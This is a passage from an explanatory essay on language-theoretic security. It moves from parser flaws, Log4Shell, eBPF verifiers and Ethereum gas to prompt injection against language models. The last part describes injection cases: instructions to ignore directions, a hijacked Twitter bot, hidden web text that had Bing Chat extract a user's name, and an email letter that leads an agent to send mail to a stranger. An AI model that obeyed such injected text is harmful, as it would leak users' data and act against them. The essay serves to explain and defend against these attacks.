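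Disagreements between parsers can create serious security flaws. A website's security certificate contains its name, and Sassaman and colleagues describe names with a zero byte in the middle. The organisation that issued certificates read the whole name, which ended in a domain the attacker owned, and approved it. Some browsers stopped at the zero byte and read only the first part, which could be the name of a bank. The attacker could then impersonate the bank, even though both parsers followed common rules for handling text.

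Intrusion detectors have a similar weakness, because they inspect network traffic on its way to another computer. If the detector and the target reassemble the traffic differently, an attacker can send traffic that looks harmless to the detector but attacks the target. A detector can therefore create a false sense of security.

Sassaman and colleagues attribute part of the problem to Postel's law, an internet principle that programs should be liberal in what they accept from others. The principle helped early systems work together despite small mistakes. But programs may interpret the same malformed message differently, and attackers can exploit the differences.

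### Vulnerabilities from the summer of 2020

*What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) sorts ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020 by root cause. The examples below come from that paper.

| What went wrong | Example | Would checking inputs against the official format have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program acted on malformed input | Ripple20: network software in hundreds of millions of devices copied data into too small a space because it trusted a length supplied by the sender | Yes |
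| The program mishandled valid input | SigRed: Windows software that looks up internet addresses used a 16-bit number for a length that could be larger | No |
| The program built faulty internal data from valid input | Another Ripple20 flaw: the software recorded a packet's length in two ways that could disagree | No, the program also had to check its own data |
| Two parsers read the same input differently | Psychic Paper: Apple's parsers disagreed about malformed comments, so an app could give itself extra permissions | Only if every parser had applied the same grammar |
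| A document changed its meaning after someone signed it | The Shadow attack: a signed PDF could show different content while the signature still appeared valid | No |

Valid input that the program mishandled made up the largest group. One Android case involved a well-formed photograph. When someone set it as wallpaper, a calculation overflowed while the phone was converting the colours, and the phone restarted. It then loaded the same wallpaper and restarted again, repeatedly. A recogniser for the photo format would have accepted this file. To prevent the fault with a recogniser, developers would have to know which valid photos their code can't handle, which is nearly the same as finding the bug.

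Ali and colleagues therefore call for tools that discover what inputs a program can actually handle. They also point out that the programme can't prevent several common flaws, including integer overflows and the use of memory after a program has released it, unless invalid input triggers them. They chose cases that involved input handling, so the study can't show what share of all vulnerabilities better parsing would prevent.

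They also report that developers have made little use of the programme since 2013, and that nobody had studied how usable its tools are. There is good evidence that poor parsing causes serious flaws, but much less evidence that ordinary programmers can adopt these tools with reasonable effort.

### Log4Shell and the JBIG2 image

Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free library that many Java programs use to keep logs. It replaced special expressions in log messages, called lookups, with other values, such as the version of Java. It searched for lookups after the program had added outside data to the message, so a stranger could trigger one by sending text that a server was likely to log, such as a username.

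One kind of lookup could contact another computer over the internet. In many configurations, Java would then load code from that computer and run it with the authority of the program writing the log. The attacker didn't need to corrupt memory, and the lookups didn't have to be Turing-complete, because the code they fetched could perform any computation.

Some organisations tried to filter out the trigger, but attackers could write it in many ways by nesting lookups. A stricter grammar for messages would also have been a poor remedy, because a log should be able to record any text, including an attack. Log4j's developers turned off the dangerous kind of lookup by default and stopped expanding lookups in messages. Like parameterised queries, this second change stopped the software from treating the text as instructions.

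The other case of 2021 involved JBIG2, a format that compresses black-and-white images. To save space, it can store a shape once and record small differences wherever the shape recurs. Its commands combine groups of pixels with logical operations. XOR gives 1 when two bits differ, and AND gives 1 when both are 1. Together they can add two bits, with XOR giving the digit and AND the carry. Longer chains of operations can add and compare large numbers.

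A normal image can use these operations only on its own pixels. A memory error in Apple's decoder let a malicious file apply them to other memory, and the attackers combined more than 70,000 commands into a small computer. The file arrived in a message, and the phone processed it without the owner opening anything. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of accidental computers, notes that attackers used the exploit against dissidents.

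The attackers needed a computer because they couldn't see the phone's memory and had only one file to attack it with. A fixed sequence of changes to memory would probably have failed, since important data sits at different addresses on different phones. The program in the image could examine memory and calculate where to make each change. In a web page, attackers might have used JavaScript for this, but here they had to build their own computer. Apple fixed the decoder and later moved more of this image processing into a sandbox.

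### Other accidental computers

*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists many systems that can run programs although nobody designed them to. The x86 processor can perform any computation using only its instruction for copying data, or only its mechanism for handling missing pages of memory. SVG images, PowerPoint animations and the card game Magic: The Gathering are also Turing-complete, if somebody keeps clicking through the slides or making the moves the game requires.

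Computations in CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, used to need repeated mouse clicks to keep going. Since February 2026, Chrome has apparently been able to run a simulated x86 processor written in CSS without clicks. JPEG XL images can run simple computations too, but the format seems to split each image into squares of at most 1,024 pixels a side, which severely limits how much an image can compute.

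Most of these discoveries create little danger by themselves, but an accidental computer matters more when it can alter something valuable. Bratus and colleagues describe the metadata in Linux program files, which the system uses to adjust a program's code when loading it. This metadata is Turing-complete, so it can transform code that has already passed a signature check. They conclude that designers should either simplify such metadata or treat it as code and sign it.

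### When the input has to be a program

Language-theoretic security explains why safer programming languages haven't ended injection attacks. Java and JavaScript prevent most accidental damage to memory, but as Bratus points out in his interview with Farrow, programs in these languages still act on inputs that their programmers didn't expect. Such programs may even be easier to exploit, since an attacker's mistakes in writing an input are less likely to crash them.

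The theory is less helpful when a valid input can do harm. Sassaman and colleagues say that validating SQL became hopeless when the language became Turing-complete. That is true if validation means predicting everything a query will do, but not if it means checking the query's grammar. In a technical report of the same year, they note that three major databases use deterministic context-free grammars for SQL. A database can always decide whether a query is well formed, even if nobody can decide whether it will finish. Likewise, a perfect JavaScript parser will accept a well-formed malicious script.

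Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be exploited even if its parser is provably correct. They also disagree with Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the mail program qmail, about least privilege. Bernstein recommended avoiding parsing wherever possible but called least privilege a distraction. Log4Shell supports Sassaman and colleagues, because much of the damage depended on what the logging program was allowed to contact and run.

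Some users do need to send programs. An analyst at a shop may want to write new SQL queries every day, and a parameterised query won't help because the analyst's text is the query. If the analyst needs only a few kinds of report, the shop can accept a small subset of SQL and reject everything else. Otherwise, it has to limit what a query can do. It can give the analyst a database account that can read sales figures but not customers' addresses, and stop any query that runs for more than a minute.

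## Languages limited on purpose and machines that charge for each step, 1993–2025

A shop that runs its analyst's queries can restrict the query language or put a limit on each query. Designers of operating systems, digital currencies and cloud services have faced the same choice, because they also wanted to accept outside programs. Some removed loops from the language so that every program would finish, while others kept loops and charged for each step.

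### Packet filters without loops

An administrator tracing a network fault usually needs only a few of the packets that reach a computer. Copying every packet out of the kernel and then discarding most of them is wasteful, so it is better to filter them inside the kernel. But a filter that never finished running there could hang the whole machine.

*The BSD Packet Filter* (McCanne and Jacobson, 1993) describes BPF, a small language for testing network packets. A filter loads part of a packet, compares it with a constant and jumps according to the result. A filter that accepts only Internet Protocol packets needs four instructions: one loads the packet's type, one compares it with the code for that protocol, and the other two return "accept" and "reject". Jumps only go forward, so no instruction runs twice, and a filter with 200 instructions finishes within 200 steps. If a filter tries to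 read past the end of a packet, it stops and rejects the packet.

McCanne and Jacobson were mostly interested in speed. The older design they wanted to replace made seven comparisons and six logical operations on every packet to find those sent to or from one computer. Their filter made at most five comparisons, and three on average. They said little about hostile filters. They joked in a footnote that a rival system for storing packets has "enough options to be Turing complete" but seems to suit no practical problem.

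Before running a filter, the kernel can confirm that it is safe by checking little more than that its instructions are valid and its jumps land inside the program. Linux still uses this language for the system-call filters that help confine containers.

### eBPF and its verifier

In 2014, Linux gained eBPF, an extended version of BPF whose programs can keep data between runs and call selected kernel functions (helpers). Companies now use it to route network traffic, trace faults and schedule work on processors. Because eBPF programs use pointers to memory, a quick check of their jumps is no longer enough to show that they are safe. Before loading a program, the Linux verifier therefore follows the possible paths through it and records the range of values each register could hold. The verifier rejects the program if any path might reach memory it shouldn't access.

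The verifier also rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. If the first record takes 300 bytes, the program allows the second at most 500, so together they always fit. The verifier records that the second write starts between 0 and 800 and is at most 800 bytes long, but it doesn't record how the starting point and the length are related. It concludes that the write could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

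At first, eBPF had no loops either. Developers had the compiler write out the body of a loop once for each pass, then kept changing their code until the verifier accepted the result (Fastabend, 2018). Linux 5.3 added loops in 2019. The patch that introduced them has the verifier simulate every pass (Starovoitov, 2019, *bpf*). If the simulation returns to exactly the same state as before, the program would repeat forever, so the verifier rejects it. Otherwise the simulation continues until the program exits or the verifier reaches its limit of one million instructions.

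A loop of two instructions that counts to a million would reach the limit about halfway and fail. The verifier thus meters the program before it runs. According to comments in Starovoitov's patch, the simulation may miss some infinite loops, and the verifier relies on the limit to catch them.

The limit applies to the total number of instructions the verifier examines across all paths, so a short program with many branches can exceed it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it. *Did you know?* (2023), a note on eBPF's size limits, explains that programs from users without special privileges have a much lower limit of 4,096 instructions. Starovoitov's patch didn't allow loops in those programs.

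Nested loops remain difficult for the BPF verifier. If a loop of 1,000 passes sits inside another of 1,000, the inner loop's body runs a million times. In *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, Zingerman (2026) proposes working out a loop's effect from how its variables change on each pass, which would spare the verifier from simulating every pass.

### Is verification untenable?

Every new feature made the verifier more complicated, and by 2024 it had more than 22,000 lines of code, about eleven times as many as its first version. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 bugs in two years, 22 in the verifier and 18 in helpers, found by searching the kernel's records for security fixes. One flaw in the verifier let an ordinary user do forbidden arithmetic on pointers, read and write kernel memory, and take over the machine.

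Spectre was a further problem, because a program that passed verification could still use it to leak data. In October 2021, Gupta (2021, *bpf*) changed Linux so that ordinary users can't load eBPF programs unless an administrator allows it, as many Linux distributions had already done. The verifier now mostly protects against mistakes by administrators and their suppliers, which is easier than containing a stranger's program.

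Jia and colleagues argue that even a perfect verifier would give a false sense of security, because verified programs do much of their work by calling kernel functions, called helpers, that the verifier doesn't examine. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and about a third could call more than 500 other kernel functions. In one test, a program that had passed verification crashed the kernel by giving a helper a bad pointer hidden inside a larger piece of data.

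In another test, Jia and colleagues used a helper that repeats a function a set number of times, which Linux caps at about eight million. If the function takes a nanosecond, eight million passes take less than a hundredth of a second. A second loop inside the first raises the total to about 20 hours, and a third raises it to nearly 19,000 years. The verifier correctly determined that a program with nested loops would finish. The researchers ran that program for 800 seconds, long enough to disrupt the kernel, and calculated that a larger one could run for millions of years.

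One proposal is to replace the restricted language with Rust, a general-purpose language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. A trusted compiler would check and sign each program, and the kernel would check the signature and use a timer to stop programs that run too long. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, built a system along these lines. They also studied 72 changes that developers had made to safe programs that the verifier had rejected. The most common remedy was to split or simplify a program that was too big, and one caching program that needed only two parts ended up with seven.

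Cai and colleagues object that the Rust approach adds a lot of software that has to be correct, and Rex's developers concede that they have to trust the Rust compiler and its tools. Cai and colleagues would keep the verifier and use proof-carrying code for the programs it can't handle. For the two records in the 800-byte buffer, the supplier sends the kernel a 33-step proof that the start and maximum length of the second write always add up to 800.

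But a proof checker can have bugs too. Cai and colleagues found 13 in one built for an earlier research system, including failures to check some proof steps. They showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel. Their replacement comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid arguments and that its running time grows at most linearly with the size of its input. It still depends on the verifier generating the right statements to prove, and it does not cover helpers.

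Other researchers also want to keep at least part of the verifier:

- Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap, in *Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions*, verify how a program deals with the kernel's resources in advance, and use checks at run time for the program's own memory and running time.
- Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*, favour small specialised languages designed so that every valid program passes the verifier.
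- Priya (2025), in *BeePL*, offers a language for eBPF with a mathematical proof that its well-formed programs use memory safely and finish.

The bug count on its own is a weak argument for abandoning verification, because Jia and colleagues don't compare verified programs with kernel modules, the traditional way to extend Linux, which can do anything. Their evidence about helpers is stronger, since 18 of the 40 bugs were in code that no improvement to the verifier would reach. Rust would only partly help with this, though. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that a more capable language would make 16 of the 249 helpers unnecessary. Most of the others give programs access to something in the kernel that a Rust program would still need, although Rust could make some of these helpers safer to call.

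*Comparing Security in eBPF and WebAssembly* (Dejaeghere, Gbadamosi and colleagues, 2023) concludes that eBPF's developers have tended to put performance before security, while WebAssembly's developers accepted some loss of speed. This fits the history of BPF, whose restrictions were originally part of a fast design for trusted users.

### Bitcoin Script and Ethereum's gas

Bitcoin, launched in 2009, attaches a short program to each payment, written in a language called Script. The program states what the recipient must supply to spend the money, usually a digital signature. Thousands of computers run these programs, written by strangers, to check transactions. A program that never finished could stall them all, so Script has conditions but no loops.

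A language without loops can still use a great deal of memory. Early versions of Script had one instruction that copied an item and another that joined two items. Using both doubles an item's length, so 40 repetitions would turn one byte into more than a terabyte. In 2010, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, disabled the joining instruction along with several others. People often give this doubling as the reason, although a limit on item size may already have kept items from growing that large.

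Vitalik Buterin proposed a more general system, Ethereum, in late 2013, and it launched in 2015. His proposal listed the lack of loops among Script's weaknesses, because without them programmers had to repeat code. Ethereum's language has loops, and its programs, called smart contracts, can hold money and call one another. To stop programs from running forever, Ethereum charges for each instruction in units called gas. The sender of a transaction sets a maximum amount of gas and pays for what the program uses.

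If each pass through a loop costs 50 gas and the sender sets a budget of 1,000,000, the loop can make 1,000,000 ÷ 50 = 20,000 passes, ignoring the fixed charge for a transaction. If it hasn't finished by then, the network stops it and undoes its changes. The sender still pays for all the gas, so an attacker has to keep paying to waste the network's time.

Ethereum counts steps because its computers have to agree on the result. With a time limit of one second, a fast computer might finish a program that a slow one had to stop. Gas makes every computer stop the program at the same instruction.

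### The DAO theft and the autumn of 2016

In spring 2016, thousands of people put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, a smart contract meant to work as an investment fund without managers. On 17 June, an attacker began to drain its funds.

The DAO's contract recorded how much ether each investor could withdraw. When an investor requested a withdrawal, the contract sent the ether before updating the record. But if the recipient is also a contract, sending it ether runs its code, and that code can request another withdrawal. Suppose the record shows 10 ether. The DAO sends 10, the recipient's code immediately requests another withdrawal, and The DAO sends another 10 because the record still shows 10.

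The attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, worth roughly $50 million, and paid the required gas for every step. Gas limited how often one transaction could repeat the withdrawal, but the attacker could send more transactions, and the gas system did not check who was entitled to the money. In July, most of the network adopted a change to Ethereum's rules that moved the stolen ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Those who objected continued the original version as Ethereum Classic.

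Some later designers responded by restricting the language. Vyper, a language for writing Ethereum contracts, forbids functions that call themselves and loops without a fixed maximum, and it can add a lock that blocks a second withdrawal while the first is in progress. In July 2023, attackers took tens of millions of dollars from contracts written in Vyper because some versions of its compiler had produced locks that didn't work. The restrictions made contracts easier to read, but people checking the source code couldn't see the fault there because it was in the compiler's output.

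Metering also depends on correct prices. In September 2016, another attacker found an instruction that looked up a contract's size for only 20 gas, although the computer often had to read its disk to do so. The attacker's transactions used it about 50,000 times in each block, the batch of transactions that the network processes together. That cost 50,000 × 20 = 1,000,000 gas, the same as the loop with 20,000 passes, but some blocks took up to a minute to check, when the network was supposed to produce a new one about every 15 seconds.

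In October, Ethereum's developers raised the price of the instruction to 700 gas, so the same budget paid for only 1,428 lookups. The attacker had also used another cheap operation to create millions of empty accounts, which every computer had to store. The developers removed these accounts after a second change in November. In 2021, they raised the price of a first lookup to 2,600 gas, as Ethereum's growing records made disk reads slower.

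The same mistake is possible wherever software counts steps that require different amounts of work. Linux's verifier, for example, counts a call to a helper function as one instruction, whether the function reads a single number or runs for years.

### Configuration and policy languages

Web designers had a different reason to prefer weak languages. *The Rule of Least Power*, which the web standards body W3C published in 2006, advises people to use the least powerful language suitable for their purpose. Its editors, Tim Berners-Lee and Noah Mendelsohn, mainly wanted information to be easy to reuse. If a weather site publishes temperatures as a table, other software can search, compare or plot them. If it publishes a program that draws a map instead, other software may have no way to extract the temperatures. The editors add that weaker languages are usually easier to secure.

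The rule leaves open what counts as suitable, and plain tables quickly become tedious. A company that describes 500 servers in a configuration file wants to write the common parts once. Several languages offer functions or conditions for such work without becoming general-purpose languages:

| | What is it for? | What does it leave out? | What do the limits make possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhall | Configuration files | Loops and recursion without a fixed bound | Comparing two files by their fully worked-out contents |
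| Starlark | Instructions for building software | Recursion, open-ended loops, and direct use of files, clocks and the network | The same result on every computer |
| CEL | Short rules inside cloud services | Every loop except a pass over existing data | Estimating the highest cost of a rule before accepting it |
| Cedar | Rules about who may do what | All loops and user-defined functions | Proving that two sets of rules allow the same requests |

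Dhall can reduce an expression to a normal form by carrying out every calculation it can. If one file lists ten servers by hand and another generates the same ten with a function, both have the same normal form. An administrator who tidies up a file can therefore compare normal forms to confirm that the resulting configuration hasn't changed. However, two functions that always give the same answer but calculate it differently may have different normal forms. As in other total languages, no method can recognise every such pair.

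Starlark is a cut-down version of Python that Google developed for its build tool, Bazel. Its designers wanted the same source code to produce the same program on any machine, so a Starlark file can't check the time or download something that might change. One implementation also lets the host program set a maximum number of steps, even though ordinary Starlark programs always finish.

Google also created CEL, the Common Expression Language. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers, uses CEL to check settings that users submit. A rule might require every item in a list to have a different name. If the rule compares each item with every other, a list of 10,000 items needs about 100 million comparisons. Because CEL can loop only over existing data, Kubernetes can estimate the worst case from the maximum length of the list, and it rejects a rule that could require too much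 computation. It also measures how much computation the rule uses when it runs, in case the estimate was wrong.

Amazon's Cedar, released in 2023, gives up the most and allows the strongest checks. It decides whether a particular person may perform a particular action, and software can use it to control an AI agent's tool calls as well. Suppose an old policy lets the finance team read invoices, and someone proposes a simpler one that lets the team read everything in the accounts folder. An administrator can check the change with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula:

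1. Cedar's tools translate both policies into logic.
2. The solver looks for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses.
3. It might find a finance employee opening a list of salaries in the accounts folder. The administrator can then correct the policy.
4. If no such request exists, the new policy gives nobody any extra access.

This result covers every possible request, while testing can try only some. Cedar's designers reported that answering such questions took about 75 milliseconds on average. They left out of the language anything that would prevent policies from being translated into a logic in which such questions can always be answered, including loops over lists of unknown length. As a result, an author can't directly write a rule that every person who approved a document must be a manager. The application has to check this and pass the answer to Cedar, and the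 proof doesn't cover that check. A solver also can't determine whether the finance team should see the invoices.

### Does Turing-completeness matter?

Critics of these languages point out that a program that is certain to finish can still take far too long. The best-known example uses XML, a text format for documents and data. An XML file can define an abbreviation, called an entity, that stands for a longer piece of text, and one entity can refer to others. Suppose the first stands for three bytes, the second for ten copies of the first, the third for ten copies of the second, and so on. After nine rounds of multiplication, a file of less than a kilobyte expands to 10<sup>9</sup> copies of the original three bytes, or about 3 GB of text. XML has no loops and does not allow an entity to refer to itself, so the expansion always finishes if the computer has enough memory.

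Software makers dealt with this by metering expansion. Since 2021, a widely used XML parser called Expat has stopped when the expanded text grows too large compared with the file. Entities can also refer to outside files, and a parser that loads them without restriction may copy a private file from the server into its reply. This flaw comes from giving the parser too much authority and does not depend on expansion.

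Even regular languages can cause outages. In July 2019, a new text pattern in a security filter overloaded the processors at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, and made much of its network unavailable for 27 minutes. A program can match a regular pattern in time proportional to the length of the text, but Cloudflare's software used a slower method that tried many ways of dividing up the text. The company's engineers had also mistakenly removed a limit on processor use a few weeks earlier.

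Gabriella Gonzalez, who created Dhall, largely agrees with the critics about running time. In a 2020 article on why Dhall advertises its lack of Turing-completeness, Gonzalez wrote that this property gives few safety benefits by itself, since a program that is guaranteed to finish can still run for longer than anyone could wait. Dhall's protection against hostile files comes more from limits on what a file is allowed to do. For example, a file fetched from the web can't read files on the user's own computer. Gonzalez sees the lack of Turing-completeness partly as a signal that Dhall is for configuration, and partly as a way to keep people from writing files that are hard to maintain.

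Removing loops is therefore a worse way to stop long-running programs than metering them. A meter is also simpler, provided that it charges the right amount for each step and that stopping a program halfway does no damage. Ethereum can undo a program's changes when the gas runs out. Jia and colleagues' proposal for Rust is harder to carry out because the kernel has to release every lock and block of memory the stopped program was using.

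Removing loops is more useful when somebody wants to know what a program will do before running it. Kubernetes couldn't estimate in advance how much computation a rule would need if the rule could loop until some condition became true. Cedar's solver couldn't be guaranteed to answer questions about policies written in Python. But making a language total isn't always enough to allow such checks. Dhall is total, yet no tool can always tell whether two Dhall functions are equivalent. Cedar's designers had to give up much more than endless loops, and they chose each limit according to what the solver could handle. A designer who intends to rely on a particular check should probably start by working out which language features would prevent it.

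Restrictions can help human reviewers too, at least if the language suits the job. A reader can follow a Cedar policy without tracing function calls. The evidence for this benefit is mostly practitioners' experience. But when eBPF developers split one program into several or write out a loop by hand to satisfy the verifier, the result is harder to review than an ordinary loop.

One compromise is to use a powerful language to produce files in a weak one. A company can generate the settings for its 500 servers with a Python program on its own computer, then send only the finished list to the service that uses them. The service has to check the list, but it doesn't have to run or trust the Python program, just as a PDF reader doesn't have to run the PostScript used to make the file. This works only when everything the program needs is known in advance, so it doesn't suit a packet filter, which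 has to respond to new input.

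## Language models connected to software, 2022–2025

By 2022, developers were also building applications around language models, interpreters that people program in ordinary English. Cedar, Starlark and even full SQL have formal grammars, but a language model has none and accepts any text.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned from so much writing that they tended to continue a request by carrying it out. If the text is an instruction to translate into French followed by an English sentence, the most likely continuation is the French translation.

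A developer could therefore build a translator by writing a fixed instruction, adding the user's text to the end, and displaying the model's output. Developers call the combined text a prompt. The user was only supposed to supply text to translate, but the model processed that text in the same way as the instruction, so the user could also supply a new instruction.

### How prompt injection got its name

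On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples of GPT-3 following instructions contained in text it was supposed to process. He asked the model to translate a sentence that said to ignore its directions and output a jeering phrase, and it output the phrase. It did so again after he added a warning to his instruction that the text might contain tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the problem after SQL injection, because in both cases a program joins trusted and untrusted text into one string. The security company Preamble says it had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI that May.

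Within days, people used the attack on a real target, a Twitter bot that a recruitment company had released to reply to posts about remote work using GPT-3. They got the bot to accuse a senator of murder and threaten the president. They didn't need to know how to program, and they could copy and adapt each other's sentences.

Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, much as programmers had tried to prevent SQL injection by quoting input, but someone found a way past that too. Others proposed using a second model to check whether an attack had taken place. Marco Buono showed the weakness of this idea with a text that also instructed the second model to report that nothing was wrong, and the model complied.

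### One stream of tokens

Willison hoped for a language model that would accept instructions and data separately, as a database does with a parameterised query. One version of GPT-3 already had separate inputs for the two, but attacks placed in the data still worked. In April 2023 he added a note that separating them reliably looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time.

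An application can store its instructions and data in separate variables, but it has to combine them into a single sequence of tokens for the model, which applies the same calculation to the whole sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that inside the model there is only ever the "next token".

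Many later models use reserved tokens to mark which part of a prompt came from the developer and which from the user. Software can stop users from typing those tokens, so the boundary can be hard to forge. But the model has only learned from examples to give the developer's part more weight. It may therefore still follow an instruction in the user's part, whereas a database has no step at which a value could become a command. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, put an instruction to translate text into French in the part of GPT-4's prompt meant for developers. He then entered text that imitated the layout of a new instruction, and GPT-4 answered in pirate English.

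Strict separation would also rule out some of what people want from these models. A database can compare a name with its records without interpreting the name, but a translator has to interpret every sentence, including commands. A user may want an assistant to act on someone else's text, such as a manager's email listing the day's jobs.

Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* compares the problem with the American telephone network of the 1960s, which sent control signals along the same line as callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free, and a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones or keep them secret, but the fraud ended only when a new system moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. Schneier sees no such repair for current language models, because they are useful when the data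 changes what they do. He expects that a researcher will eventually find one.

Willison (2022) argues in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that a filter that works 99% of the time only delays an attacker. Programmers can fix SQL injection by correcting a mistake in syntax, but English prompts have no formal syntax to correct. Developers who switch to a new version of a model also have to retest every defence, since the new version may respond differently to the same words.

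David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally complete cure. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could cure his compiler by giving it capabilities, but David C expects some risk to remain in any system built on a language model, and advises against using one where that risk is unacceptable. The comparison seems to identify the cause correctly but wrongly suggest that a complete cure exists. None of these writers has proved that separating instructions from data is impossible. Their evidence is that every attempt so far has failed, and they have a plausible explanation for why.

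### Instructions from somebody else's web page

In the first attacks, users typed hostile text into applications themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described a more serious form, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions where the application is likely to find them and waits for someone else to use the application.

Bing Chat, a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, could answer questions about the page on the screen. Greshake and colleagues hid text on a page that told Bing Chat to secretly find out the user's real name and offer a link to the attacker's site with the name hidden in the address. Willison reports that this worked. Mark Riedl, an academic, added white text on a white background to his own web page, and Bing began to describe him as an expert on time travel.

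Greshake and colleagues list many other ways to deliver instructions, including emails, shared program code, images, and text that a victim copies from a website and pastes into a chatbot. A short instruction can tell the model to fetch a longer one, so the text a filter checks may contain little of the attack. If an application saves notes between conversations, the instructions can persist in those notes.

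Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted text with running untrusted code. An email assistant fits the comparison closely because it meets Cohen's three conditions for a virus: people share messages, the assistant can pass them on, and it treats them as instructions. The researchers point out that an email could therefore tell each assistant that reads it to send copies to others. Their evidence is mainly demonstrations, some on test applications they built themselves, so it shows that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed.

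### A translator in two versions

The damage such an instruction can do depends on what the application lets the model affect. Suppose Alice runs an importing business and uses a translation application for letters from French suppliers. In the first version, she pastes in a letter and the application displays the English translation.

A dishonest supplier can add a sentence that tells the model to change the price in the translation. Alice may lose money if she relies on it, but the application hasn't accessed her files or contacted anybody. If she types a silly instruction herself, only she sees the answer. The harm is this limited only if the application displays nothing but plain text. Some chatbots loaded pictures from any web address in the model's output, and Willison describes how an attacker could have the model put private text from the conversation into such an address. The user's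 computer would then send the text to the attacker when it requested the picture.

Alice doesn't have to paste text into the second version. It reads her mailbox, translates new letters and emails the translations to her accountant. The developer gives the model two tools for this, one that reads messages and one that sends them.

1. A stranger emails Alice a letter in French. One sentence asks for her three most recent messages to go to an outside address.
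2. The application adds the letter to the prompt, after the developer's instruction.
3. The model outputs a tool call that reads the three messages, and then another that sends them to the stranger.
4. Ordinary software carries out both calls with Alice's authority.

The model and the hostile sentence can be the same in both versions. If the model in the first version outputs the same tool calls, Alice sees a few lines of odd text on her screen. The harm in the second version comes from the software that executes the calls.

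The developer can reduce that harm without making the model harder to fool. Ordinary software could select one letter at a time, give the model only that letter, and always send the result to the accountant. The stranger could then no longer obtain Alice's mail, but could still get a false bank account number to her accountant. Willison suggests showing the user each message before sending it, but considers this only a partial protection. Judging by Word's macro warnings, people who approve many harmless messages will probably stop reading them.

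### Tool calls and structured outputs

Alice's mail program needs a recipient, a subject and a message as separate inputs, and generally can't extract them from a paragraph of English. Developers therefore ask models for structured output, which is text in a fixed format such as JSON that labels each piece of data. In a tool call, this text names a tool and supplies its inputs. To answer a question about rain, a model might output the name of a weather tool, the city and a request for the forecast. The application parses this output, calls the weather service, adds the reply to the prompt and runs the model again.

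Before language models were connected to them, databases, mail programs and command lines received most of their instructions from code that a programmer had written and could test. Afterward, they also received instructions from a model that a stranger's text could steer. Von Hippel and Miyazono argued in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025) that this makes both structured outputs and tool calls problems for language-theoretic security.

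They worry that developers add features to structured-output parsers as customers ask for them, paying little attention to how complex the format becomes. The parser usually runs alongside the rest of the application, without a sandbox. An attacker who can influence the model's output can try to make it produce text that exploits a flaw in the parser. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites one such flaw from 2025 in vLLM, a program for running models on servers. vLLM's parser for one coding model's tool calls passed some inputs to a Python function that evaluates text as code, so a suitable tool call could run a program on the server.

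Many systems prompt the model for valid JSON but don't enforce it. Willard and Louf developed a stricter method, in which the software removes any token that would break the required grammar before picking the next one. If the grammar requires a number, the model can't output a word. This guarantees that a tool call is well formed, but a well-formed call can still be harmful, such as one that emails Alice's messages to a stranger.

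For tools, von Hippel and Miyazono want a safety system that enforces policies, such as a ban on deleting data or a limit of 100 weather queries per second. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce rules of this kind. If a policy is too hard to write, they suggest a sandbox, such as one with a temporary copy of the database. The sandbox would protect the original from damage, but the copy contains the same secrets, so the application would still need a rule about who may see the answers.

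They asked Maitai, a company that hosts models and directs requests to them, how common these features are. About 21.2% of its customers' requests used structured outputs and 32.7% used tool calls. Few requests used both, so slightly more than half used one or the other. These figures cover only Maitai's customers, who may not be typical.

Von Hippel and Miyazono also surveyed five founders of start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, though they call the results anecdotal. Four founders used structured outputs or specialised languages, one had written a custom parser, and four expressed concerns about security. None allowed AI systems to change live software without human approval. Outside the survey, one founder described a system that let a model rewrite the company's software after an error and put the new version into use if it passed a single test.

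### Frameworks that ran what the model wrote

Most developers connected models to tools using frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, rather than writing the code themselves. These frameworks assemble prompts, send them to a model and act on the output. Some also answered questions by running code. Because models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic, a framework would prompt the model to write a Python program that calculated the answer, run the program, and show the user the result. A visitor to a website built this way could ask for the average of a column of sales figures, but could also get the model to write a program for a different purpose, which the framework would then run.

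In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for flaws that allow remote code execution, where somebody on another computer can run programs of their choice. They built a tool that searched the source code of 11 frameworks for paths from the functions developers use to functions that execute text as code. They found 20 flaws in 10 of the frameworks, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20.

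They then tested 51 public applications that seemed likely to be affected:

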